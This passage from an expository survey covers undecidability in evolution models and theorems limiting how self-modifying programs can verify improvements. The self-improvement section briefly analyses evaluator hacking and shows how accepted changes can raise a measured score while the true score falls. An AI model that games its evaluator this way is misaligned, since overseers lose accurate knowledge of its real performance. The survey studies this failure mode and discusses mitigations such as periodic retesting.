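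Chaitin counted how many mutations the organism must try to reach BB(*n*). Exhaustive search needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and a designer who always chose the best mutation would need about *n*. The random walk needs between *n*<sup>2</sup> and *n*<sup>3</sup>, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe as a quadratic overhead. A mutation that corrects the *k*th digit must specify *k*, so its probability is somewhat below 1/*k*. Correcting *n* digits in turn takes somewhat more than 1 + 2 + … + *n* tries, or about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2. When *n* is 1,000, the random walk needs at least half a million tries, compared with about 10<sup>301</sup> for exhaustive search.

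These figures are numbers of mutations, not computing time. Many mutated programs never stop, and rejecting them in the model requires solving the halting problem at every try. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the answers. Natural selection has no oracle, but it only has to favour organisms that are surviving and reproducing now, which is easier.

The version in Hernández-Orozco and colleagues is deterministic. At each stage it moves to the longest-running program that halts among those within *w* mutations of the current one. It increases *w* by one after a failure and resets it to one after a success. Its organisms generate the busy beaver numbers in order, so their depth rises without drops. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that computing this system would require solving the halting problem. The paper's only example of strong open-endedness is therefore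 uncomputable, although the theorem is about computable systems.

The paper defends the example by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating solutions to the problem of survival. It may be impossible to tell whether a lineage will survive indefinitely, but anyone can recognise an extinction once it has happened, so the question can fairly be called semi-decidable. But this gives no reason to think that the complexity of living things grows the way the busy beaver numbers do.

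### Other measures and larger drops

The theorem depends on treating random objects as simple, which step 3 of the proof requires. If complexity meant the length of a string, a counter would be strongly open-ended, since its numbers never get shorter, and a program could easily list the times at which they get longer. The limit on drops matters just as much, because without it the counter would qualify under all the measures above, since it passes through every number and so reaches ever more complex ones.

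Such a limit may not hold for evolution. A blog review of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues points out that organisms may simplify, specialise or stay much the same for long periods. The definition concerns the state of the whole system, so a parasite that loses genes need not lower the complexity of the biosphere, but a mass extinction might. Gershenson cites the theorem as showing that undecidability and irreducibility are conditions for open-ended evolution, though not for emergence in a broader sense. For open-ended evolution, this is true at most under the strong definition, and only with suitable complexity measures.

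Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that computability limits the growth of complexity in a similar way under every "adequate" measure, but they do not define "adequate". Bennett's logical depth is the shortest time in which any program close to the minimum length can produce a string. It poses a difficulty for the conjecture, and it too rates random and orderly strings as simple.

Bennett found a way to generate deep strings. A simple version runs every program shorter than *n* bits for *T* steps and outputs the first *n*-bit string that none of them has printed. Such a string always exists because there are more *n*-bit strings than programs shorter than *n* bits. This procedure is itself a short but slow program for the string, and no program shorter than *n* bits can produce it within *T* steps.

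Hernández-Orozco and colleagues reply that what counts as "close to the minimum length" varies with *T*, so the growth in depth might not be stable under a fixed allowance above that minimum. Setting *T* to 2<sup>*n*</sup> partly answers this objection, because *T* is then as easy to describe as *n*. For any fixed allowance, the depth of the *n*th string exceeds 2<sup>*n*</sup> once *n* is large enough. A simple program can therefore produce strings whose logical depth eventually exceeds any given level and stays above it. The depth may still spike at some values of *n*, so it is unclear whether the sequence meets the strong definition. They do not settle this question, but note that a low upper limit on the depth of all computable sequences would bear on whether P and PSPACE differ.

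### Open-endedness in finite systems

All these results require infinitely many states. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) proposes a definition of open-endedness for systems with finitely many. A ring of *w* cells, each 0 or 1, has 2<sup>*w*</sup> states, so under a fixed rule it must start to repeat within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps. If something outside the ring changes its rule, the same state can have different successors, and the ring may go longer without falling into a cycle. Its evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states or of rules runs for more than 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps without starting to repeat, and innovative if no fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. An open-ended system must be both, so only a system that is part of a larger one can qualify.

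Adams and colleagues tested small rings, which they call organisms, that switch among the 256 elementary cellular automata. They compared three ways of changing the rule:

- Organism and environment together set the rule. The environment is a second ring with a fixed rule. At each step, the computer compares how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the two rings. If a pattern occurs in the organism at least as often as in the environment, the computer flips the corresponding entry in the organism's rule table. In one example only 101 qualifies, which turns Rule 30 (00011110) into Rule 62 (00111110).
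- The environment alone sets the rule. It has eight cells, and they serve directly as the organism's rule table.
- Chance sets the rule, by flipping each entry with a probability of one half at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. For the method in the first results column, the two rings had equal width.

| Cells in the organism | Organism and environment | Environment alone | Chance |
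|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.7 | 0.0005 |

With eight cells, the team found no open-ended runs when the environment alone or chance set the rule. When organism and environment set it together, open-ended runs were more common in wider environments. For seven-cell organisms, their share rose from 1.06% to 5.34% as the environment grew to two and a half times the organism's width. Adams and colleagues conclude that, of these mechanisms, only rules that depend on a system's own state keep working at larger sizes. The evidence covers five widths, from three to seven cells, and the percentages fluctuate considerably between them.

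An organism and an environment of seven cells each, together with the organism's rule, have 2<sup>22</sup> possible combinations. Running the pair for about 4.2 million steps is therefore enough to find every state it will ever reach, so undecidability plays no part in this system. Whether open-endedness requires undecidability depends on how open-endedness is defined.

### Self-reference and evolutionary transitions

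*Biological arrow of time* connects undecidability with the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of cells with nuclei or of multicellular life. It starts by contrasting two kinds of loop. Ants lay a pheromone trail that in turn guides them, but the colony stores no description of the trail, so copying it would require copying the entire pheromone field. An organism's DNA holds a compressed description of the organism, so copying the DNA is enough to reproduce the organism in a similar environment.

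The paper's central conjecture is that a system that encodes itself in this way always leaves something out, because there are more possible forms than its code can express. The gap appears as a conflict, for example between the interests of single cells and those of the group. A major transition resolves the conflict with a new code, but the new code has gaps of its own, so the process never ends. The paper models this on Turing's hierarchy of oracles. A machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can solve that problem, but it cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. That requires a stronger oracle, and so on without limit.

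The paper presents the oracles as an interpretation, not as a mechanism that organisms contain. A weak point of this interpretation is the claim that there are more forms than codes. The claim rests on Georg Cantor's proof that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers, which is a fact about infinite collections. Genomes and complete descriptions of organisms are both finite, so one could number each 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor's argument does not show that there are more of one than the other. A particular code may well be too limited. For example, a code with twenty amino acids cannot specify a protein that contains a twenty-first. But a code can gain an extra symbol without anything solving an undecidable problem.

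The same paper lists three ingredients of undecidable dynamics: programs that can serve as data, an unlimited medium, and the ability to negate. Living things arguably have all but the unlimited medium. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls this account of self-modelling qualitative and proposes a numerical threshold for when self-modelling begins, which would make part of the account measurable.

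### Does the biosphere have a fixed state space?

Every theorem above assumes that one can specify all possible states in advance, even if there are infinitely many. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) denies that this is possible for evolution, much as Beckage and colleagues do. Physicists can write equations of motion because they know beforehand which quantities matter, such as the positions and momenta of billiard balls. Evolution keeps changing which quantities matter, and on this view nobody can state the changes in advance, so no law determines its course.

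Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, develop the argument using the idea of an affordance, a possible use of one thing to accomplish another. The swim bladder of fish probably evolved from a lung that had taken in water. A sac holding both air and water could then gauge buoyancy, which no lung had done before. Similarly, a screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. It can also short an electric connection, but nobody could have used one that way in 1265. Kauffman and Roli hold that the number of uses is indefinite, that the uses have no natural order, and that one cannot deduce a new use from the old ones.

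Some researchers conclude that neither set theory nor any mathematics built on it, including numbers, can describe how new uses for objects emerge. Their main reason is the axiom of extensionality, which says that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. They argue that since nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, nobody can prove whether the two sets of uses are the same.

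The axiom of extensionality states what makes two sets identical. It does not require that anyone be able to list their members or prove them equal. No program can list all the programs that run forever, yet those programs form a set that mathematicians prove theorems about. Members of a set don't need a natural order either, since one can number the items in a heap in any order. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, describe their argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", and say that it does not parallel Gödel's theorem.

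A more direct objection is that physics already supplies a state space. In the published reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a referee asked whether the positions of an organism's molecules could serve as one in principle, however unwieldy the calculation. Kauffman and Roli answered that the obstacle is "ontological", meaning that it lies in the world and not just in our knowledge, because possibilities themselves are ontological. *Biocosmology* (2022) takes a middle position, counting possible biospheres in a space defined by the system's degrees of freedom but still holding that nobody can write deterministic laws for the growth of biological complexity.

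Kauffman and Roli also reply that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so we must explain the parts by the whole. That may be the best way to explain a heart, but it does not make the lower-level description incomplete. In the soup of programs, the success of whole replicators explains which bytes become common, even in runs where the starting bytes determine everything that follows.

In another reply, about approximate theories, they argue that nobody can assign probabilities to possibilities or estimate the error in a forecast without knowing the full range of possibilities. This argument is persuasive for functions that no one has thought of, but less persuasive for traits that biologists can already name, such as the ability to feed on citrate in Lenski's experiment.

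If Kauffman and Roli are right, neither Day's theorem nor that of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues applies to the biosphere. But Kauffman and Roli's examples support only the more modest conclusion that people's concepts limit which forecasts they can think of making. A forecaster in 1265 could not have asked whether anyone would short a circuit with a screwdriver, because the forecaster had no concept of a circuit. The examples do not show that a question about which molecules will be where, once someone has posed it, lacks a computable answer.

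## Theorems on checking whether a self-modification is an improvement

A program that rewrites its own code can test a new version before adopting it, whereas natural selection tests a new variant by letting it live. Typically, one part of the system proposes a change, and an automatic check, such as a test suite or a second AI model, accepts or rejects it. Whether the system keeps getting better depends largely on how well the check recognises improvements.

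*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check that always finishes can recognise improvements perfectly for all programs. It also proves that a perfect check exists for a more limited measure of performance, but that a system can get worse while passing it every time. The paper's three main theorems have formal proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

### The check and the score

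The current program is *p* and the proposed replacement is *q*. Each program has a true score, which represents what its designers care about. In the main proofs, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Observing a program may never reveal that it scores 0, because a program that is still running might later stop and output 1.

A check receives the texts of *p* and *q* and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts *q* only when *q* scores higher than *p*, and complete if it accepts every such *q*. The difficulty is having both properties, since a check can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

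### Kleene's recursion theorem

The impossibility proof uses a candidate that runs the check on itself, so the candidate needs access to its own text. It can't contain a full copy of that text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem solves this problem. It states that for any program *f* that turns every program text into another program text, there is a program *e* that computes the same function as *f*(*e*).

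Let *f*(*e*) be a program that performs some task using the text *e*. The theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves the same as *f*(*e*), so it performs the task using its own text. In effect, a programmer can include the instruction "get your own text" in any program.

The trick is to store a description of part of the program and use it twice. An English sentence can do the same:

```
Write this twice, the second time in quotes: "Write this twice, the second time in quotes:"
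```

Following the instruction reproduces the whole line, including the quoted part. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine works similarly. The machine makes two copies of a description of itself, builds a new machine from one copy and attaches the other to the new machine. A program can also keep the reconstructed text in memory and use it as data, for example as input to a check.

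### No check accepts exactly the improvements

Suppose that a check V always finishes and is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues derive a contradiction as follows:

1. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a program *q* that gets its own text and runs V on *p* and *q*. If V accepts, *q* outputs 0. If V rejects, *q* outputs 1.
3. If V accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound.
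4. If V rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

*q* always stops because V does, so anyone can find its score by running it. A different check could classify *q* correctly, but that check would fail on some other candidate.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as not all such functions score the same. The score could be the average reward an agent earns in some environment.

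For a single fixed *p*, the result also follows from Rice's theorem, because being better than *p* is a non-trivial property of the function that *q* computes. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their mathematical tools are classical. They add, among other things, the explicit candidate, which is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They present it as the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing its task well. The comparison is loose, because a system that games its tests only has to pass them while performing badly, whereas the candidate must also be good if it is rejected.

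### Searching for one improvement

A system may not need to judge every proposal correctly if it can find a good one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search that receives *p* and a program E, which produces an endless list of proposals. The search may read E's code. It must always finish, returning an improvement if the list contains one and otherwise reporting that it found none. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover this task, because it concerns classifying programs rather than finding an example.

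The search still can't succeed for every E. Let the first proposal be a program *q*, and let every later proposal be *p* itself, which scores 0. By Kleene's theorem, *q* can run the search on *p* and this same E. If the search returns *q*, *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search returns anything else, *q* outputs 1, so the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

The result fails without the requirement that the search always finish. Suppose we already know that *p* scores 0, and let the search run all the proposals in parallel until one outputs 1. This search finds an improvement whenever there is one, and never returns a bad proposal. On the list above, *q* waits for the search to finish while the search waits for *q* to output 1. Neither ever happens, so *q* scores 0 and there is no improvement to find, but the search runs forever without reporting this.

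### Random, hidden and changing checks

A check that tosses coins can't reliably recognize improvements either, even though *q* can't compute in advance how the coins will fall. Suppose such a check always finishes, accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program could then go through every possible sequence of tosses (about a million for 20 tosses) and work out the exact probability of acceptance. If it accepted *q* whenever that probability was at least one half, it would be a perfect check that uses no randomness, which is impossible.

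Hiding the check's code makes *q* harder to construct, but *q* still exists, so a guarantee that covers all programs remains false. Hiding the code may prevent errors in practice if nobody ever proposes a program like *q*, though Moser and colleagues warn that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden check from its past decisions. Giving the check a memory doesn't make the guarantee true either, because in each state of its memory it behaves like a fixed check and fails on some candidate.

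The theorems don't cover a check that consults a person, since a person is not part of the program. They also give no evidence that people would judge better.

### Predicting the next version

These are worst-case results. Each check fails on some candidate, but the proofs don't establish how often it fails on the candidates that a real system proposes. A system could make a thousand successful improvements using a check that is wrong only about programs it never proposes. Moser and colleagues state that the theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful checks.

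The theorems don't rule out predicting the system's next version. Whether a check will accept a given proposal is decidable, because the check always finishes and we can run it. If the part that makes proposals also always finishes, we can run the whole loop and obtain the exact code of the version after 1,000 rounds, given the same inputs and random numbers. However, no general method can determine whether that version scores higher than the first.

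### Checks with a time limit

Real checks have time limits and consider finitely many proposals. Moser and colleagues define a measured score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals to *B* and the time for producing each one. A search can then run *p* and each proposal for up to *T* steps and return the first proposal with a higher measured score than *p*. This search always finishes, and it finds such a proposal if one is produced within the limits. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as a program can compute them in advance.

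The program *q* no longer makes the search fail. *q* must finish running the search before it can output anything, and the search runs *q* for up to *T* steps. If *q* finished within *T* steps, its run would contain a complete simulation of itself plus some extra steps, so the run would have to be longer than itself. Therefore *q* runs out of time, its measured score is 0, and the search correctly reports that it found no improvement.

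If *q* keeps running after the time limit, it eventually detects that the search did not choose it and outputs 1, so it was an improvement by the true score. The search's guarantee still holds, since it covers only the measured score, but the search has missed this improvement.

An appendix to the paper extends the method to agents that act in an environment. It requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on computation per action, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. Under these conditions, the search can calculate an agent's expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With four possible observations per step, there are up to about a million histories after ten steps and about 10<sup>18</sup> after thirty, so an exact calculation can become impractical. If the rewards or probabilities can be arbitrary computable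 real numbers, it may be impossible to decide whether one agent's expected reward exceeds another's. A check can then accept only changes it can show to be better by some minimum margin.

### How the true score can fall while the measured score rises

A guarantee for each change doesn't guarantee the result of several changes. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs and 2*k* tasks. A program's true score is the number of tasks on which it eventually outputs 1, and its measured score is the number on which it does so within the time limit.

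For *k* = 3 there are six tasks and four versions of the program. In the table, "fast" means the program outputs 1 immediately, "slow" means it outputs 1 just after the time limit, and "wrong" means it outputs 0.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
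| 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each version speeds up one task and ruins another. The check measures the gain but not the loss, because the ruined task was already too slow to count. It therefore accepts all three changes, and the measured score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. An observer who extrapolated the measured score would forecast further progress.

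No program in this series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the check. The decline is real only if slow answers have value, since version 3 is the best of the four for a user who needs an answer within the time limit. The example shows only that such a decline is possible, not that it is common.

A somewhat longer time limit would reveal the slow answers and therefore the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for each round, with occasional retests at a longer one, for this reason. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the retesting schedule.

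### The Gödel machine

A system could require a proof that a new version of itself is better, instead of testing that version. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, known facts about its environment, the costs of its actions, and the rewards it should maximise.

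The machine works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite together with a possible proof. The instructions for building proofs can add only axioms and valid inferences, so every finished proof is correct relative to the axioms.
2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

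If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the proof must account for any better rewrites it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal". This optimality applies to the decision to switch and depends on the axioms, so a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite if the axioms misdescribe the environment.

A machine of this kind must ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement, even with unlimited time and memory. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, it must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every improvement that follows from a given set of axioms by going through all the proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements and nothing else. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would run any program *p* while watching the list for the pair made up of *p*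 and a program that outputs 1 immediately. That pair would appear exactly when *p* never outputs 1. If the proofs missed only finitely many improvements, we could add those to get a complete list, so they must miss infinitely many.

For example, such a machine can get stuck with the program *p* described earlier, which searches a set of axioms for a contradiction. Let *p* search the machine's own axioms and output 1 if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, *p* scores 0, and any program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. But the machine can't prove from its axioms that *p* will never find a contradiction, so it can't prove that any program is better than *p*.

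Schmidhuber also considers a weaker requirement, that the machine prove only that a rewrite is at least as good. This is enough in the example, because nothing scores higher than 1, but not in general. Suppose there are two tasks, *p* searches for a contradiction on both, and *q* solves only one. Then *q* is at least as good as *p* only if the axioms are consistent, so the machine again can't prove that it is.

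Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry us, since people can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt changes based on tests and accept that some will be mistakes. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of AI coding agents, likewise use benchmark scores in place of proofs. They can adopt improvements that nobody could prove, but a change can also raise the score without doing what the designers want.

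### When has a system finished revising?

A self-improving system may eventually stop changing its answers without anyone being able to tell that it has. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that this can happen even if each answer changes at most once. Suppose a system answers "no" when asked whether a program stops, and changes its answer to "yes" if it later detects that the program has stopped. Every answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct. But no method can compute, for every program, a time after which the answer will not change, or even a time at which the answer is correct, because either would solve the halting problem.

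People often stop a process when its results have stayed the same for a while, but how well this works can depend on the mixture of inputs. Lu tested such a rule in a simulation where a learner asks a teacher for answers and stops once its predictions have stayed unchanged twice. When 10% of the inputs came from the full range and the rest from a restricted part of it, the learner stopped with an error rate above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials. When only 1% came from the full range, this happened in fewer than 1% of trials.

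A learner can be certain that it has finished if it knows enough about the possible answers. In one of Lu's examples, the teacher chooses some of the last three binary digits and reports, for each number the learner asks about, whether an odd number of the chosen digits are 1s. Suppose the teacher chose the last two digits. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the teacher answers no, yes and yes. A teacher who chose only the third digit from the end would give the same answers, so the learner can't tell which digits were chosen. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only the last two digits fit the answers, and it can then answer correctly for every whole number without further help.

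This certainty comes from knowing that only the last three digits matter. Lu proves that no program can always work out such facts from code. Even for two candidate programs that always finish, no general method can produce a finite set of test inputs that always reveals any difference between them. For example, one candidate may always return 0, while the other returns 1 on input *t* if some third program has stopped within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. Running both candidates on a valid set of tests would reveal whether the third program ever stops, which no general method can determine.

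Lu also proves that a program can't gain the ability to solve the halting problem by revising itself. A universal machine can simulate the whole process, including changes to the part that makes the improvements, so if the process always ends with an answer, some ordinary program gives the same answers. This result doesn't limit practical improvement, since a program can become faster, more accurate or more useful without solving anything uncomputable.

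In a more speculative part of the theory, Lu makes the modelling assumption that stages in an AI system's development correspond to oracles of increasing power. Lu proves that no finite set of observed answers could confirm this assumption, because a computable set of answers would always fit those observations too.

### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to build a program that improves itself by simulation. The program gets its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version, which can then do the same. They use Rice's theorem to show that any evaluator that always finishes must accept some changes that are not improvements or miss some that are. They also prove that their design is equivalent to a Gödel machine if its evaluator accepts only proofs of benefit and its modifier searches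 for them. The equivalence follows largely because these are the Gödel machine's main parts.

Another of their theorems is that such a program can reach every possible program text through a series of self-modifications. But the proof uses a modifier chosen to go through all the possible texts. Without outside input, a program with a particular modifier follows only one path, and if the modifier returns the text unchanged, the program never changes. The proof supports the narrower conclusion that the format of the text does not by itself protect any part of it from modification.

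The same qualification applies to their conclusion that safety rules written into a program's text can't be guaranteed from within. Some modifier could delete a given rule, but a particular program's modifier may never change it, and someone who reads the code may be able to prove that it never will.

Zhang and colleagues' central thesis is a conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can model its own workings well enough, and that below this threshold its improvements stall or degrade. They claim that current language models remain below the threshold, but that is an interpretation of experiments on how well models predict their own behaviour and correct their own errors. The mathematics doesn't establish that the ability to simulate itself separates a system that keeps improving from one that stalls.

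### Going beyond a fixed set of axioms

A Gödel machine ignores rewrites whose benefit it can't prove or disprove from its axioms. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose using failed proof attempts to extend the axioms. A failed attempt may reduce a statement to simpler ones that the system also can't prove or disprove. The system can then create two successors, one that adds a simpler statement as an axiom and one that adds its negation.

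They prove that if the original statement is undecidable from the axioms, so is at least one of the simpler ones, and that either this simpler statement or its negation can be added to the axioms without causing a contradiction. No general method can determine in advance whether a statement is undecidable or just needs a longer proof. Some of the new systems may therefore be inconsistent, and Hegelich and colleagues expect later reasoning and experience to eliminate those that fail.

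Consistency is also a weak requirement, because a consistent axiom can be false. If a reliable set of axioms neither proves nor disproves that it contains a contradiction, adding the false axiom "these axioms contain a contradiction" creates no inconsistency. But a machine that adopted this axiom could prove the false claim that a search for the contradiction will succeed. It might then replace a program that solves one of two tasks with a program that searches forever and solves neither.

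The paper's main theorem is that a system with a fixed program and starting state can't keep producing stages that each add some minimum amount of information not computable from the earlier stages. This is because the starting program and the number of stages are enough to reproduce the whole history. For example, if a million-bit program runs for a billion stages, its history has a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than a million bits. If each stage added even one bit of new information, the complexity would be about a billion bits.

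The theorem is correct, but it applies to every deterministic program that receives no outside input, including Rule 30 and a simple counter. It doesn't show that such a program will stop improving or producing new forms. Coin tosses are also enough to supply the required kind of novelty, because no program can compute them from earlier tosses. The connection with intelligence is therefore an interpretation, which Hegelich and colleagues base partly on the philosophy of Kant and Hegel.

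They conclude that lasting novelty depends on groups of agents that share an external memory of unlimited size. Such a memory removes the limit of a finite number of states, but it doesn't supply new information by itself. If the agents and the memory follow fixed deterministic rules, the whole group is still a single program with a short description. Any further information has to come from outside sources, such as experiments, users or random events.

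## Proofs that some questions can be answered in advance

The impossibility theorems apply to questions with no time limit about processes with no memory limit, and they rule out only methods that work in every case. If any of these conditions is missing, the question may be answerable in advance. Progressive evolution, in Day's sense, and time-limited checks of self-modifications, both discussed earlier, are examples.

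### Time limits

Running a computable, deterministic process for *T* steps settles any question about those steps, such as whether a founder's descendants will take over a ring of organisms within 1,000 generations. This requires at most the computation needed to run all *T* steps, and less if the event happens early or the process has a shortcut.

Even with a time limit, a question may take a lot of computation to answer if it covers many starting states. Everett (2026) studies such questions in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*. Each string of *n* bits specifies a starting point, and the problem is to determine whether any of these points lands in a given target region after exactly *n* steps. Trying them all takes about a thousand runs when *n* is 10, but about 10<sup>30</sup> when *n* is 100.

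Everett proves that if every method of answering such a question takes exponential time, the system must have positive topological entropy. Roughly, this means that the number of distinguishable trajectories grows exponentially with time, as it does in many chaotic systems. The theorem covers continuous systems that are confined to a bounded region and that a computer can simulate efficiently. It doesn't show that any of these systems has a question that hard. Proving that one does would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

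A deadline also doesn't help a predictor whose forecast feeds back into the process. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) design an experiment in which a photon can reach either of two detectors. A controller runs the predictor on a full description of the experiment, then adjusts the equipment so that the photon reaches the detector that wasn't predicted. The predictor therefore gives its answer on time, but the answer is wrong. The outcome is still decidable, since an outsider can run the predictor and reverse its answer. Wani and colleagues propose preventing a forecast from influencing the run it predicts, although this also excludes some useful controllers.

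### Finite memory

Reachability questions are decidable for a deterministic process with *n* bits of memory, because it must start to repeat within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. An observer can detect the repetition without recording past states by running two copies from the same starting state, one twice as fast as the other, until both are in the same state again. The slower copy is then on the cycle, and after it has gone round once more, no new states can appear.

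The difficulty is the number of states. The table shows how long a computer would need to go through them all at a billion steps per second.

| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |

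Some processes cycle much sooner. If a rule gave each state a randomly chosen successor, a run would repeat, on average, after about 1.25 times the square root of the number of states. With 100 bits, that would take about 16 days. But a 100-bit counter goes through every state before it repeats. For the soup of programs, even the square root is too large to help, because the number of states has twenty million digits and its square root has ten million.

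These questions remain decidable when mutation is random. If the probabilities are known fractions, a program can list which states can follow which and use the list to calculate the probability of ever reaching a given state. The list needs an entry for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so this is practical only for small systems.

### Invariants

Some guarantees about a process require neither simulating it nor limiting its memory. They rest on an invariant, a property that every step preserves. If the starting state has the property, every later state does too.

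Consider a population that lives on 12 units of a resource. Each organism divides its units between two traits, size and speed, and a shared pool holds the rest. A living organism needs at least one unit. Four kinds of event can occur:

- Mutation moves one unit from one of an organism's traits to the other.
- Feeding moves one unit from the pool to an organism.
- Reproduction divides a parent's units between the parent and a child.
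- Death returns an organism's units to the pool.

A short history might look like this, with each organism's size and speed in brackets:

```
event          pool   organisms             total
start            4    (3,1) (2,2)             12
mutation         4    (2,2) (2,2)             12
feeding          3    (2,2) (3,2)             12
reproduction     3    (2,2) (2,1) (1,1)       12
death            7    (2,1) (1,1)             12
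```

Every event moves units without creating or destroying any, so the total is always 12. Whatever random events occur, there will never be 13 organisms, and no organism will ever have a speed of 13. These forecasts would still hold if each organism also carried a program of unlimited length that decided when to feed and reproduce, even though such a population could carry out any computation, and so no method could answer every question about its future.

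Durand, Formenti and Róka, in *Number conserving cellular automata*, give a method for deciding whether a cellular automaton's rule always preserves the sum of the cells' values, in time proportional to the size of the rule. Moreira, in *Universality and Decidability of Number-Conserving Cellular Automata*, proves that sum-preserving automata can simulate every one-dimensional cellular automaton. The construction replaces each cell of value *a* with two cells, *a* and −*a*, which change together so that their sum stays at zero. Since some one-dimensional automata are universal, some sum-preserving ones are too. We can therefore be certain that the sum in such an automaton will never change, even though no method can answer every question about which patterns will appear.

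An invariant rules out only states that lack the property. For instance, conservation alone doesn't determine whether one organism will ever hold all 12 units, because that state also has a total of 12. The total is a very coarse summary of the population. Coarse-graining is the search for more informative summaries that follow their own rules.

In principle, every true forecast that a state will never occur can be proved with an invariant, the property of being reachable from the process's starting state. But checking whether a state has this property is the original problem. Some of these forecasts have no invariant that a program can verify, for the same reason that no reliable set of axioms can prove all of them.

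### Settling machines one at a time

People can settle many individual cases of the halting problem even though the general problem is undecidable. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts when started on a tape of 0s. The longest run that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. To prove this, they checked 181,385,789 machines, which were enough to represent all 16.7 trillion possible ones.

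Simulation was enough for the machines that halt. For most of the others, the team found a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and that the machine can never leave. Membership in this set is an invariant. In the simplest case, a machine in state A reads a 0, writes a 0, moves right and stays in state A. The property "in state A, with only 0s under the head and to its right" holds at the start, and every step preserves it, so the machine never halts.

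Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these machines starts to repeat only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, which would take about 10<sup>35</sup> years at a billion steps per second. Researchers did not have to run it that far to prove that it never halts. The proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, checked the whole result in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state machines, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

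Machines with six states are harder to settle. As of 2025, about 1,214 of roughly 33 billion remained unsettled. One of these, Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a probabilistic estimate, the chance of this is below one in 10<sup>224,000,000</sup>, so it is an excellent forecast that Antihydra will never halt. But Blanchard and colleagues had not proved this, and they expect a proof to be very difficult.

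### Languages in which every program halts

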